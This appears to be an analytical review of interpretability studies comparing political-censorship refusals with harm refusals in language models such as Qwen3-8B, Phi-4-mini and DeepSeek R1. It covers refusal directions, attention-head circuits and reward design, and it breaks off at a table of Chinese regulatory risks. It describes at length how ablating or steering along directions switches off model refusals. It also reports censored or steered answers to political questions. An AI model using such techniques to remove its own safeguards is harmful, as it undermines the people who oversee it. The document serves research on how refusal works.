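According to an analysis on a web forum, refusal directions mostly track whether a text is a command or a statement. The analysis tested nine small models on 20 sets of four short texts, with each set varying both this form and the content, such as a bomb or a candle. Form had about eight times as much effect as content along the refusal direction it used. A second direction was built only from commands, which should cancel out the effect of form, but it still separated commands from statements better than it separated harmful content from harmless content.

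This forum post has had no formal review, and its method differs from the usual one in important ways. Its main direction comes from pairs of stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", whereas Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless prompts, as did Frank. The analysis averages over every token, while most studies of refusal examine the end of the prompt. It also compares commands with statements, so it has no data on questions, the usual form of prompts about history.

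The surprising result for the second direction could also come from the size of the change to the prompt. Turning a command into a statement changes nearly every word's role, which probably moves the residual stream a long way. A large movement will have some component along almost any direction, including one unrelated to sentence form. So the analysis gives good reason to control for sentence form, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on it. Showing that would require changing the direction in a running model and observing the replies, as Arditi and colleagues did to show that their direction controls refusal.

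Frank matched his prompts to avoid this problem. In his larger political collection, "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is paired with the control "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?", and each harmful request is paired with a harmless one of similar structure. If the smaller collections used for the cosines are matched as closely, the effect of the prompts' form should mostly cancel out within each direction.

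Matching within each pair doesn't remove every effect of form, though. A model may recognise danger differently in a command, where someone is asking for help, than in a question about the past. The harm direction would then be specific to harmful commands and the political direction to sensitive questions, so part of the distance between them would come from form. To rule this out, researchers could write both subjects in both forms and check whether the harm directions from commands and questions match before comparing either with the political directions.

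### Gates and amplifiers

Directions show what a model represents at a layer. To find out which components turn that information into a refusal, Frank examined individual attention heads in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. In the circuit he describes, a gate head in the middle layers detects the sensitive content and starts a signal towards refusal. Amplifier heads in later layers strengthen that signal but can't easily start it themselves.

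To tell them apart, he takes a sensitive prompt $s$ and its matched control $c$, and lets the model begin a reply to the control. He then measures how surprising that reply is to the model after each prompt. Call the average surprise per token $\ell$. The control's reply is normally more surprising after the sensitive prompt, by a gap of

$$G = \ell(s) - \ell(c).$$

Next he swaps the activity of a single head $h$ between the two prompts:

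$$N_h = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S_h = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c).$$

A head's necessity, $N_h$, is positive if swapping in its activity from the control prompt makes the ordinary reply less surprising after the sensitive prompt. Its sufficiency, $S_h$, is positive if swapping in its activity from the sensitive prompt makes the ordinary reply more surprising after the control prompt. For example, if the surprise is 3.0 after the sensitive prompt and 1.0 after the control, the gap is 2.0. If the first swap lowers 3.0 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1, or 5% of the gap. A gate has both necessity and sufficiency. An amplifier has necessity but little sufficiency, because it has nothing to strengthen without a signal from earlier layers.

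Frank then set the gate's output to zero and checked whether later heads contributed less to the words that open a refusal. The table's last column gives the number of later heads whose contribution fell by more than sampling error could explain.

| Model | Heads in the model | Gate | Gate's necessity, share of the gap | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | layer 17, head 17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |
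| Phi-4-mini | 768 | layer 13, head 7 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | layer 13, head 2 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. For the gate in Qwen3-8B, Frank combined necessity and sufficiency into one score, then randomly flipped the signs of the effects 10,000 times, and none of the resulting scores matched the real one. In a smaller check on 20 pairs of prompts, zeroing the gate weakened the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for a random head at a similar depth.

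The two-part description does not fully fit Phi-4-mini, where the head that Frank regards as the main amplifier contributed slightly more to refusal after he zeroed the gate. In Qwen3-8B, he applied the swapping test to only ten heads, which he had shortlisted by another method, so a stronger gate could exist among the other 1,142.

The surprise measure also picks up the change of subject between prompts, a problem that is most serious for political prompts. A reply to the question about the Berlin Wall will probably mention Berlin, which is surprising after a question about Tiananmen even if the model would answer that question. A head that only carries the name of the place could therefore score as necessary. Zeroing the gate is better evidence here because it measures a push towards refusal words.

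### When people read the replies

To see whether these internal effects change what a model writes, Frank tested Phi-4-mini with 120 prompts under six conditions: no intervention, an intervention on the gate alone, and interventions on four larger groups of heads. Two people who didn't know which condition a reply came from labelled 198 of the 720 replies as refusals or non-refusals. They agreed on 194, and a third person decided the other four.

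The untouched model refused all 33 prompts in its part of the sample. With the gate disrupted, it refused 32 of 33. Disrupting a mixed group of 26 heads reduced refusals to 14 of 33. For 15 prompts, people labelled responses both from the untouched model and from the model with a group of ten heads disrupted across several layers. Of those 15, 11 changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way.

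The gate therefore does not by itself determine whether Phi-4-mini refuses, even though it affects later heads. The model seems to have enough other routes to refuse without it. Frank decided to label only a subset after the first reader had attempted 320 replies, which makes the test less rigorous than a planned one, but he selected the subset without using the replies or their labels. A drop from 33 refusals to 14 is also too large for the choice of sample to explain.

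In Gemma 2 2B, disrupting a whole group of heads hardly changed behaviour, with refusals falling from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30 by an automated count. The internal measurements were also poor at predicting which replies would change. In Phi-4-mini, one internal score correlated with refusal at 0.43 across all conditions, but within a single condition the correlation was −0.09, with a wide margin of error. The score mostly reflected which intervention Frank had applied.

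Attention heads are only part of the path. The other components of each layer, which process one token at a time, supplied about 23% of the direct signal on varied prompts and 61% on prompts about a single topic. By one internal measure in Qwen3-8B, the strongest of these components mattered more than the gate. The two kinds of refusal could therefore share a gate and still differ in much of the processing around it.

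### Similar circuits in different models

The abstract of *How Alignment Routes* presents political censorship and harmful requests as two test cases for one kind of circuit. Judging from the appendices, though, Qwen3-8B appears to have been given political questions, while Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B were given harmful requests. If so, the results show that political processing in one model has a similar form to harm refusal in two others, but not that any head is used for both in a single model.

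A similar form is weak evidence of a common mechanism. Whenever a model responds to a feature of a prompt, some component has to carry information from the relevant words to the place where the reply begins, and later components have to act on it. Replying in French to a French question might well involve an early trigger and later heads that strengthen it. Frank tested only political censorship and harm refusal, and did not compare them with behaviour unrelated to refusal.

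The political half of the evidence also contains few refusals. Three language models acting as judges counted 9 refusals among Qwen3-8B's replies to the 120 political questions, eight about Tiananmen and one about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In a separate run, two human readers marked 22 and 44 of the replies as refusals, so the count depends heavily on what the reader considers a refusal. By all of these counts, Qwen3-8B answered most of the questions used to study its gate. The gate may help to select any special treatment of a sensitive subject, including a steered answer, rather than refusal in particular.

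Some subjects also led to refusal more easily than others. Frank added the political direction to the matched control questions, which concern other countries, and gradually increased its strength. By the highest strength, Qwen3-8B refused 75% of the controls for internal party politics or Xinjiang, and 50% of those for internet censorship. The controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong never produced refusals, only steered answers. The exact percentages mean little because there were only eight questions per subject and the labels were automated. The pattern suggests that a political signal can lead to refusal or to steering, depending on the rest of the question.

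Frank claims in his ICML abstract that twelve models from six companies show the same circuit pattern. He is more cautious in the full paper about the nine models beyond the original three, where he only searched for candidate heads and did not check their effect on later heads or on replies. In Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the chosen head can't be a gate in his sense because it is in the last layer and has no later heads to trigger. The choice of head can also depend on the number of prompts, as with the cosines. In Llama 3.2 3B, the chosen head was in layer 13 with 16 prompt pairs but in layer 27 with 120.

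Running Frank's existing 120 political pairs and 120 harmful pairs through Qwen3-8B would directly test whether the two kinds of refusal share attention heads. If head 17 in layer 17 acted as the gate for both, they would share part of their routing. If each had its own gate but both gates fed the same later heads, they would share only the final stages. Separate gates and separate amplifiers would favour two mechanisms, though the components that work on single tokens could still connect them. The test would also need to include enough political questions that Qwen3-8B refuses, analysed separately from those it answers.

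## Switching off one refusal and measuring the other

Switching off one refusal can show whether either refusal depends on the directions. Computing the cosine between the directions can't, because it leaves the model unchanged. For example, after switching off the refusal of politically sensitive history, a researcher might find that the model answers questions about Tiananmen but still refuses to help with explosives.

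A single mechanism could still produce that result if the political refusals were weaker. Suppose a model uses the same refusal signal for every subject and refuses whenever the signal exceeds 1. Political questions produce a signal of 1.5 and dangerous requests a signal of 4. If a researcher subtracts 1 from both, the signals fall to 0.5 and 3, so the model answers the political questions but still refuses the dangerous requests.

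The reverse test can rule this out, because in this imaginary model no subtraction could end the refusals of dangerous requests and leave the political ones in place. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about brain injuries. A patient who loses one ability and keeps another may have lost the first only because it is harder, but if a second patient shows the opposite pattern, the two abilities must be at least partly separate. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

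In each half of the test, the researcher has to check that the intervention removed the targeted refusal, and then measure the other refusal. None of the four closest studies reports both measurements for both halves of the test on a single model.

### Political refusals fall and harm refusals stay

García-Ferrero and colleagues report the clearest evidence for separate mechanisms. In an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, they computed a direction that separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers, then subtracted it while the model ran. The refusal rate on 340 prompts about Chinese politics fell from 92.35% to 23.82%, while the rate on 100 harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud and disinformation, stayed at 99%. But in two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, the same method reduced both kinds of refusal.

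| Model | Political refusals before | Political refusals after | Harm refusals before | Harm refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.4% (89.0–94.7) | 23.8% (19.6–28.6) | 99% (94.6–99.8) | 99% (94.6–99.8) |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.5% (77.0–85.2) | 34.7% (29.8–39.9) | 98% (93.0–99.4) | 78% (68.9–85.0) |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89.1% (85.4–92.0) | 32.6% (27.9–37.8) | 99% (94.6–99.8) | 55% (45.2–64.4) |

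The brackets hold 95% intervals. They are not in the paper but follow from its percentages by Wilson's formula, which is more reliable near 100% than the usual plus-or-minus. For a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

These intervals account only for chance in the choice of prompts. Even with only that uncertainty counted, the large model's true rate of harm refusal after steering could be as low as 94.6%, so the test might have missed a drop of a few points. The drops in the two small models are far too large to be due to chance.

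The political percentages include more than refusals. A second language model judged the replies, under instructions to count party slogans, changes of subject and even gibberish as refusals. The unmodified Qwen model did decline to say what happened in Tiananmen Square, adding "Let's talk about something more positive." Other replies were steered answers, and the paper doesn't give separate totals. If most of the replies counted as refusals were steered answers, as with R1, then much of the fall from 92% to 24% was a change in steering, which is weak evidence about whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

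Some of the lost refusals may also have been harm refusals. The political set includes prompts that incite insurrection or involve acts with severe legal consequences, and García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30 to 40% reasonable for it. That rate would mean 102 to 136 refusals, but the steered model made only 81. Any loss of harm refusals here wouldn't show up in the 99% figure, which was measured on a different set of prompts.

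The researchers also did not check whether the new answers were true. The steered model's long account of Tiananmen lists the activist Chen Ziming among the notable victims, but he died in 2014.

### Eight versions of the same intervention

The 99% result is the best of eight that García-Ferrero and colleagues obtained with the large model. They tried two sets of prompts, one only about China and one much broader, with four formulas for turning each set into a direction. In the other seven versions, harm refusals fell to between 81 and 92%.

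| Prompts behind the direction | Political refusals | Harm refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 23.8% | 99% (94.6–99.8) |
| China only | 27.1% | 82% (73.3–88.3) |
| China only | 33.2% | 81% (72.2–87.5) |
| Broad | 33.7% | 84% (75.6–89.9) |
| China only | 47.4% | 90% (82.6–94.5) |
| China only | 55.0% | 91% (83.8–95.2) |
| Broad | 58.8% | 92% (85.0–95.9) |
| Broad | 67.1% | 87% (78.8–92.2) |

In the six middle rows, the versions that removed more political refusals also removed more harm refusals, perhaps because each direction contains some of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

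The top row breaks this pattern and is hard to explain with a single signal and two thresholds. The first two versions left about the same share of political refusals, so if there were only one signal, both must have weakened it by about the same amount. They should then have left similar shares of harm refusals, but they left 99% and 82%. Picking the best of eight results exaggerates the gap somewhat, but not enough to explain it. If the true rate were 92%, a test with 100 prompts would give 99 or more refusals only about once in 430 tries.

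So the large model's political refusals can fall sharply without its harm refusals falling too. The intervention also lowered accuracy on a set of hard engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, but most other test scores changed little.

García-Ferrero and colleagues did not run the reverse test. Nobody knows whether this model would still refuse questions about Tiananmen if its refusals of harmful requests were switched off.

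### Does size keep the refusals apart?

García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that the 80-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to represent different kinds of refusal separately, while the 4-billion-parameter models compress them together. They did not test this.

Their results give some reason for doubt. After the intervention, the small reasoning model refused 34.7% of political prompts and 78% of harmful ones. Two versions of the intervention left the large model refusing political prompts at nearly the same rate, while it refused 81% and 84% of harmful prompts. With 100 prompts, those rates are too close to 78% to show a real difference. At equal levels of political refusal, the large model therefore did clearly better in one of the three versions.

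The two small models are the same size and ended with about the same share of political refusals, but the one that reasons before answering kept 78% of its harm refusals and the other only 55%. Something besides size must explain this gap. Reasoning, or the training that goes with it, is an obvious candidate, and the large model also reasons.

The architectures also differ. The large model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 3 billion of its parameters, fewer than the small models use. An automatic search also chose a different intervention strength for each model, and García-Ferrero and colleagues tried only one version on the small models but eight on the large one. If they had stopped after one version on the large model, they would most likely have reported a loss of harm refusal there too.

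Model size may still matter. A test would have to apply the same versions of the intervention to several models from one family that differ only in size.

### Where the harmful prompts went

The selectivity may come from how García-Ferrero and colleagues fitted the direction rather than from the model. Their broad set includes a collection of harmful prompts that Cyberey and Evans had used, but they don't explain whether they counted these as refused or answered.

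The number of harmful prompts is also unclear. The broad set has 1,497 political prompts and 3,712 others, which makes 5,209, but the paper gives the same total after adding the harmful prompts.

It matters a great deal which side they were on. Let three numbers stand for politics, harm and a refusal signal that both subjects share. Refused political prompts sit at $(1,0,1)$, refused harmful prompts at $(0,1,1)$ and ordinary prompts at $(0,0,0)$. If the refused side contains political and harmful prompts in equal numbers, the direction is

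$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1,0,1) + (0,1,1)\big] - (0,0,0) = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1).$$

Subtracting this lowers politics, harm and the shared signal together. A model that went on refusing harmful requests after that would be strong evidence for separate mechanisms. If the harmful prompts instead make up half of the other side, the direction is

$$v = (1,0,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0,1,1) + (0,0,0)\big] = (1,\ -0.5,\ 0.5).$$

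Subtracting this direction raises the harm number and lowers the shared signal only half as much. Harm refusals would therefore tend to survive even if the model had a common refusal stage. Their survival would show that the model can tell political subjects from harmful ones, which the cosines already suggested for several models.

The paper's general method sorts prompts by whether the model refuses them, and this model refuses nearly all harmful requests, so the harmful prompts belong on the refused side. But the paper also describes the refused side of the broad set as "politically sensitive prompts", which would exclude the harmful prompts.

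The China-only versions avoid this problem because they contain none of these harmful prompts. Harm refusals fell in all four, to between 81 and 91%, which is consistent with the idea that the harmful prompts protected harm refusal in the best version. However, the broad set also added mathematics, code and everyday conversation, and harm refusals still fell in three of its four versions. Refitting the best version without the harmful prompts would show whether they protected harm refusal.

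García-Ferrero and colleagues also tried adding the direction instead of subtracting it, using questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing. Refusals rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. When they tried to reach 100%, the model refused most ordinary prompts too. The direction therefore seems to contain a general refusal component as well as a political one, though some of the refusals in that last test may have been gibberish, which the judge also counted as refusal.

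Before removing the political direction from a model, Frank deliberately subtracted whatever it shared with prompts about safety, mathematics, coding, reasoning and writing. This is sensible for a clean edit, but subtracting the overlap with safety biases the test towards finding separate mechanisms. In the R1 derivative, the only model where he compared the two, the cleaned and uncleaned directions gave identical refusal rates.

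### Too few refusals to remove

Frank removed his political direction from four models and reports that refusals disappeared in all of them, though most had few refusals to begin with. The table shows the number of political refusals before any intervention and the largest change that removing an irrelevant direction produced in the same test.

| Model | Political refusals before | Largest change from an irrelevant direction |
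|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 72 | 2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 of 48 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 48 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 derivative, 7B | 2 of 48 | 2 |

In Phi-4-mini, removing an irrelevant direction, one for sentiment, raised refusals from 3 to 7. That change of 4 is larger than the biggest fall that removing the political direction could have caused, which was 3. In the R1 derivative, the change from removing the irrelevant direction equalled the biggest possible fall. Only Qwen3-8B had enough refusals for a fall to be convincing.

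Even there, the effect depends on which political direction Frank removed. Removing one that he computed from Tiananmen questions cut refusals from about 100% to zero, but that direction may be specific to Tiananmen. Removing one that he computed from eight subjects lowered refusals on the 72 prompts from 23.6% to about 18%. That is a difference of three or four prompts, which is hardly better than chance, since removing an irrelevant direction had changed two.

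The Tiananmen result had another weakness, which Frank points out himself. He had also used four of the eight test prompts to choose the strength of the intervention. He repeated the experiment with separate prompts and concluded that the problem was solved. But the model refused none of the ten new test prompts even without the intervention, so the repeat could not show that the intervention removed refusals.

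People read 32 replies per condition from GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and the R1 derivative, but these add little evidence. Six replies were evasive before any intervention, five after removing the harm direction, and four after removing the political direction. Before intervention, 31 of the 32 replies fell into categories other than refusal, so at most one was a refusal. Six evasions out of 32 could reflect a true rate from 9 to 35%, so differences of one or two replies are not evidence of an effect.

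Frank concludes that editing the political direction does not disrupt safety behaviour in the models where the two directions are perpendicular. But the paper doesn't report how often any model refuses dangerous requests after the political direction is ablated. Its ablation results cover only political questions, so they can't support that conclusion.

Yadav and colleagues had many refusals to study, but in American models and mostly on subjects other than history. Their 3,600 prompts came partly from censored tweets and partly from sensitive Chinese prompts that they rewrote for other countries. When they erased the concept of politics from the models' representations of the prompts, refusals fell from 63.06% to 14.89% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 20.95% to 9.36% in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 7B.

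If Llama had refused these prompts only because they sounded dangerous, erasing politics should have made little difference. Yadav and colleagues fitted the erasure on 150 political prompts and 150 harmful prompts about non-political taboos, so that it would remove politics but not harm.

They already had 150 taboo prompts but did not report how often the models refused them after the erasure. If that rate had also fallen to 15%, the erasure would have damaged refusal in general.

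Their refusal rate also leaves out failed replies, meaning irrelevant or nonsensical ones, and they don't give the share of failures after the erasure. This could matter a lot. Suppose that Llama refuses 63 of 100 prompts and answers 37, and that the erasure turns 57 of the refusals into nonsense and changes nothing else. The refusal rate becomes

$$\frac{6}{6 + 37} \approx 14\%,$$

close to the published figure, without one new answer. That is an extreme case, but the risk is real. In another of their tests, on reworded prompts without any erasure, 87% of Llama's replies were failures. A safety classifier built on a Llama model stopped working entirely after the erasure.

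### Removing harm refusal instead

Of these researchers, only Frank reports the reverse test on political questions. He writes that removing the harm direction ends political censorship in Qwen3-8B. He suggests that the two kinds of refusal interact at a later stage even though their directions are perpendicular, but he labels this an interpretation, not a confirmed finding.

His own table contradicts the premise. With the harm direction removed, 35% of 48 replies were still refusals, 23% were evasions, 13% were partly factual, and 15% were garbled. None was accurate. With the political direction removed, none of 96 replies was a refusal and about 1% were evasions, although most of the answers were wrong.

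Removing the harm direction may still have had some effect. If the 48 replies were to the kind of Tiananmen question that Qwen3-8B refuses nearly every time, 35% would be a large fall. But the table has no figures for the unmodified model, and it pools interventions of very different strengths. The weak ones may have left most refusals in place, and the strong ones may have garbled the text.

The harm direction is doubtful because Frank appears to have used the early version, based on 8 pairs of prompts, which he later found unreliable. He mentions the 120-pair version only when discussing the cosines. The early version's cosine with the political direction was as high as 0.45 in this model, so removing that harm direction also removes some of the political direction.

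To see how much, let $c$ be the cosine between the two directions and $\alpha$ the strength factor that multiplies the subtracted part. The share of the political difference that remains along its own direction is

$$1 - \alpha c^2.$$

A strength factor of 4 leaves almost 99% of the difference if the cosine is 0.06, the better estimate, but only 19% if it is 0.45. An impure harm direction could therefore weaken political refusal directly, even if no later stage handles both.

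The paper also doesn't report whether Qwen3-8B stopped refusing dangerous requests when Frank removed the harm direction, so the 35% is hard to interpret. Political refusals might have persisted because they rely on a separate mechanism, or because the intervention didn't switch off harm refusal.

Cyberey and Evans offer a better way to run the reverse test. They computed a "refusal–compliance vector" from harmful and harmless instructions, giving more weight to prompts where the model's response was clear-cut. The vector clearly controls harm refusal. In eight models, including three from the Qwen family, steering against it lowered the average probability of refusing 100 harmful requests from 0.66–0.97 to 0.02–0.16. Steering towards it raised refusals of ordinary instructions from at most 0.03 to 0.47–1.00.

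They did not publish results for this vector on questions about Chinese politics. The closest example is from Llama 2, which refused to write a social media post in favour of legal euthanasia on the grounds that it would promote "illegal or unethical activities". With the vector turned down, the model offered arguments for the post. Euthanasia is a matter of public debate, so the vector affects more than requests for dangerous help. However, the original refusal still treated the post as harmful.

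The reverse test would need some care even with this vector. When Cyberey and Evans removed only the part of the residual stream that lies along it, the probability of refusal settled near 0.5. They got the much lower figures by also steering the model towards compliance. That extra steering might override political refusals that don't normally depend on the vector, so removal alone would be the fairer test. The 7-billion-parameter R1 derivative would suit this test because it refused 23% of harmful prompts and 32% of political ones before any steering.

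Cyberey and Evans did study political prompts in that model, but with a separate vector for whether it skips its reasoning. They give examples of political questions the model answered after steering, without reporting refusal rates for political or harmful prompts. Harmful prompts fell between harmless and political ones along this vector, and the model responded to a few as it did to political prompts. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, for example, it skipped its reasoning and praised China's "core socialist values".

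## Whether both refusals are trained with the same data and rewards

Experiments on a finished model can't show how its developer trained it, so documents published by developers and regulators are better evidence. But neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has published the examples it used to train its models to refuse political questions, so part of the answer rests on inference.

### From a written policy to a refusal

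Developers usually introduce a topic into post-training by first naming it in a written policy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes most of the steps that follow. Qwen3Guard is a guard model, a classifier that judges whether prompts and replies are safe.

The team divided its policy into categories, collected sample prompts for each, and had language models write more. For explosives, it told the models to include words such as "TNT". It also paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't treat the word "make" as evidence that a prompt was unsafe. Several Qwen models then voted on the label for each text, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The team trained the classifier on more than 1.19 million of these examples.

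A developer can use such labels to pick example refusals for a chat model to imitate, or let the classifier score the model's replies during reinforcement learning. In the second case, the model receives only a single score for each reply, so political and dangerous requests share a reward unless the score takes the category into account.

### One label or two

Suppose a chat model writes four replies to a request for bomb instructions and four to "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" It answers each prompt twice and refuses twice. Refusals get a reward of 1 and answers get 0, under a content policy that classifies both the instructions and the factual history as unsafe.

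DeepSeek's training method compares each reply with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, the push towards that reply is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Both groups have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every refusal +1 and every answer −1, whatever the subject.

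With separate labels, the developer can choose a different penalty for each subject.

| Reward scheme | Bomb request: answer / refusal | Tiananmen question: answer / refusal | Push towards refusing the Tiananmen question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "unsafe" label | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | +1 |
| Separate labels, no political penalty | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | none |
| Separate labels, half penalty for politics | 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 1 | +1 |

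In the last row, the developer penalizes a political answer half as much as bomb instructions, but training discourages both equally. The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, which is also half as large, so the difference cancels out. Separate labels therefore protect political answers fully only if the political penalty is zero or if another reward, such as one for helpfulness, outweighs it.

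Training both refusals with the same data and rewards can still change different parts of the model. Training strengthens whatever internal signals led to the rewarded reply, and those could be signals of danger for a dangerous request and of Chinese politics for a question about sensitive history.

### Politics beside violence and crime

Qwen3Guard's policy lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" alongside violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, self-harm and other categories. Despite its broad name, the category covers only deliberately spreading "false information about government actions, historical events, or public figures" that is demonstrably untrue and could cause harm. A true account of the Tiananmen killings should be safe under this definition.

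The labels may not follow the definition closely. The Qwen Team tested its classifier on a private Chinese collection of 1,412 prompts (862 labelled harmful) and 4,038 replies (half labelled harmful) about politically sensitive topics. Most of these labels differed from those given by guard models from other developers. The F1 scores below combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of harmful texts the model flagged. The last column shows scores on general harmful and harmless prompts translated into Chinese.

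| Guard model | Political prompts | Political replies | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 19.8 | 28.0 | 70.3 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 17.8 | 17.7 | 82.0 |
| NemoGuard (Nvidia) | 5.7 | 26.3 | 60.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 48.3 | 46.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict setting | 88.6 | 90.4 | 88.0 |

A guard that flagged every political prompt would score about 76, because 61% of the prompts are labelled harmful. If Llama Guard's flags were at least as accurate as random guesses, its score of 19.8 means it caught only 11 or 12% of the prompts labelled harmful. A poor grasp of Chinese can't explain this, given Llama Guard's score on general prompts.

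A classifier that has learned to detect dangerous content doesn't automatically flag Chinese political content unless political examples are added to its training data. The other guards may well detect the subject without classifying it as harmful. Without access to the collection, outsiders can't tell whether its "harmful" prompts are falsehoods or accurate history. PolyGuard-Qwen scores higher than the other outside models, perhaps because its developers made it by retraining a Qwen model.

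Meta's low score fits the categories it uses for its classifier, Llama Guard. *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduces a version of the classifier's instructions, with categories that include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm and elections. Apart from elections and a slot for custom rules, none is political, and none concerns history. But these are one company's categories for a classifier, and they don't fully describe how its chat models behave. Llama 3.1 8B refused most of Yadav and colleagues' political prompts, so a model can refuse political content without a category for it.

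Other developers have put politics and dangerous topics on the same list. *SentGuard* (2026) defines politically sensitive topics in almost the same words as Qwen3Guard. *LionGuard 2* (2025) lists the categories of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, which include "Controversial Topics, Politics" as well as drugs, weapons and terrorism. *LionGuard 2* puts the politics category in the milder of its two levels of misconduct, and drugs and weapons in the more serious one. A developer who uses only the safe-or-unsafe verdict from such a dataset loses this distinction and could unintentionally teach a model to avoid politics.

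### Qwen3Guard as a training reward

The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard as a reward in an experiment on Qwen3-4B. The classifier outputs a verdict and a category, but the reward used only the verdict. In the simpler version, a reply earned 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 if it judged either one "controversial" or unsafe. A political answer and a set of weapon instructions would therefore have received the same score if the classifier flagged both.

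The published experiment doesn't show that this happened, because its training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of dangerous requests. The team doesn't report training on its political collection or testing the result on political questions. The experiment also can't explain the refusals that Frank studied in Qwen3-8B, because Alibaba built Qwen3Guard from finished Qwen3 models, too late to use it in training them. Alibaba may have used earlier classifiers with the same categories, but it hasn't disclosed whether it did.

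The simple reward had an obvious weakness. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then tried a second reward, which adds a helpfulness score $h$ from another model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ h) & \text{if the reply is unsafe,} \\ \min(-5,\ h) & \text{if it is a refusal,} \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Refusals fell to 5.3%, below their starting rate, while the share of replies that a separate guard model classified as safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%. The model had learned to answer dangerous requests safely, usually without refusing them.

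If this reward were applied to political history, it would favour steered answers. If the classifier marked an accurate account of Tiananmen as unsafe, it could earn at most −10, and a refusal could earn at most −5. A fluent answer that left out the killings would keep its full helpfulness score. Alibaba may or may not have trained on political prompts this way, but such a reward would produce the change Frank observed in newer Qwen models, which refuse less and follow the party's account more closely.

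### What DeepSeek discloses about R1

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025, also published in *Nature*) describes a similar single label. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with replies, labelled each reply "safe" or "unsafe" according to "predefined safety guidelines", and trained a reward model to predict the label. It used another 12,000 questions about harmlessness in reinforcement learning. The description of the reward model doesn't list the categories in the guidelines, so it doesn't show whether they cover political content.

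The paper's safety tests don't settle the question either. DeepSeek divides its in-house test into discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics, with 28 subcategories. The test's description mentions no political category, yet R1 censors a wide range of political subjects. The published test categories therefore don't fully show what DeepSeek trained R1 to do.

The smaller R1 derivatives provide indirect evidence about where R1's censorship came from. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate about 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. R1 was trained on the same examples, but then had a final stage of reinforcement learning that included the safety reward. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, the derivatives censored almost none of the prompts that R1 censored. If the 800,000 examples had taught R1 to censor, the derivatives should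 have censored more of them.

The final stage is therefore the more likely source, which makes it more likely that R1 learned to avoid both political and dangerous content from one reward model. This inference is far from certain, because the derivatives started from different models, which may have learned less from the same examples, and one derivative refused political prompts far more often in Cyberey and Evans's tests. DeepSeek may also have used training data that it doesn't describe.

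A shared reward could explain why R1 tends to leave its reasoning blank on political questions. According to DeepSeek-AI, the safety reward model scores the whole response, including the reasoning. When someone asks for a weapon, the model can reason that the weapon would hurt people and then refuse, without writing anything unsafe. Reasoning about Tiananmen tends to state the facts, as QwQ's did, and if the guidelines count those facts as unsafe, an empty reasoning section scores higher. The same reward would then lead R1 to write out its reasoning in harm refusals but leave it blank in political ones. DeepSeek doesn't propose this explanation, and its paper supports another possibility. DeepSeek also trained R1 on simple queries such as "hello" with no reasoning, and stock political replies could have entered the data in the same form.

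### China's list of 31 risks

Chinese rules list political and dangerous content together, though they address political content much more explicitly. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 4 begins by requiring providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidding incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

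China's cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, turned these principles into a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document sets the standard for the security assessment required by Article 17 of the measures. It requires companies to write labelling rules for all 31 risks on its list, and to correct problems with any of them through "targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning". Under its general provisions, providers should also watch for long-term dangers, including the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

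A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Its text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), divides 31 risks into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
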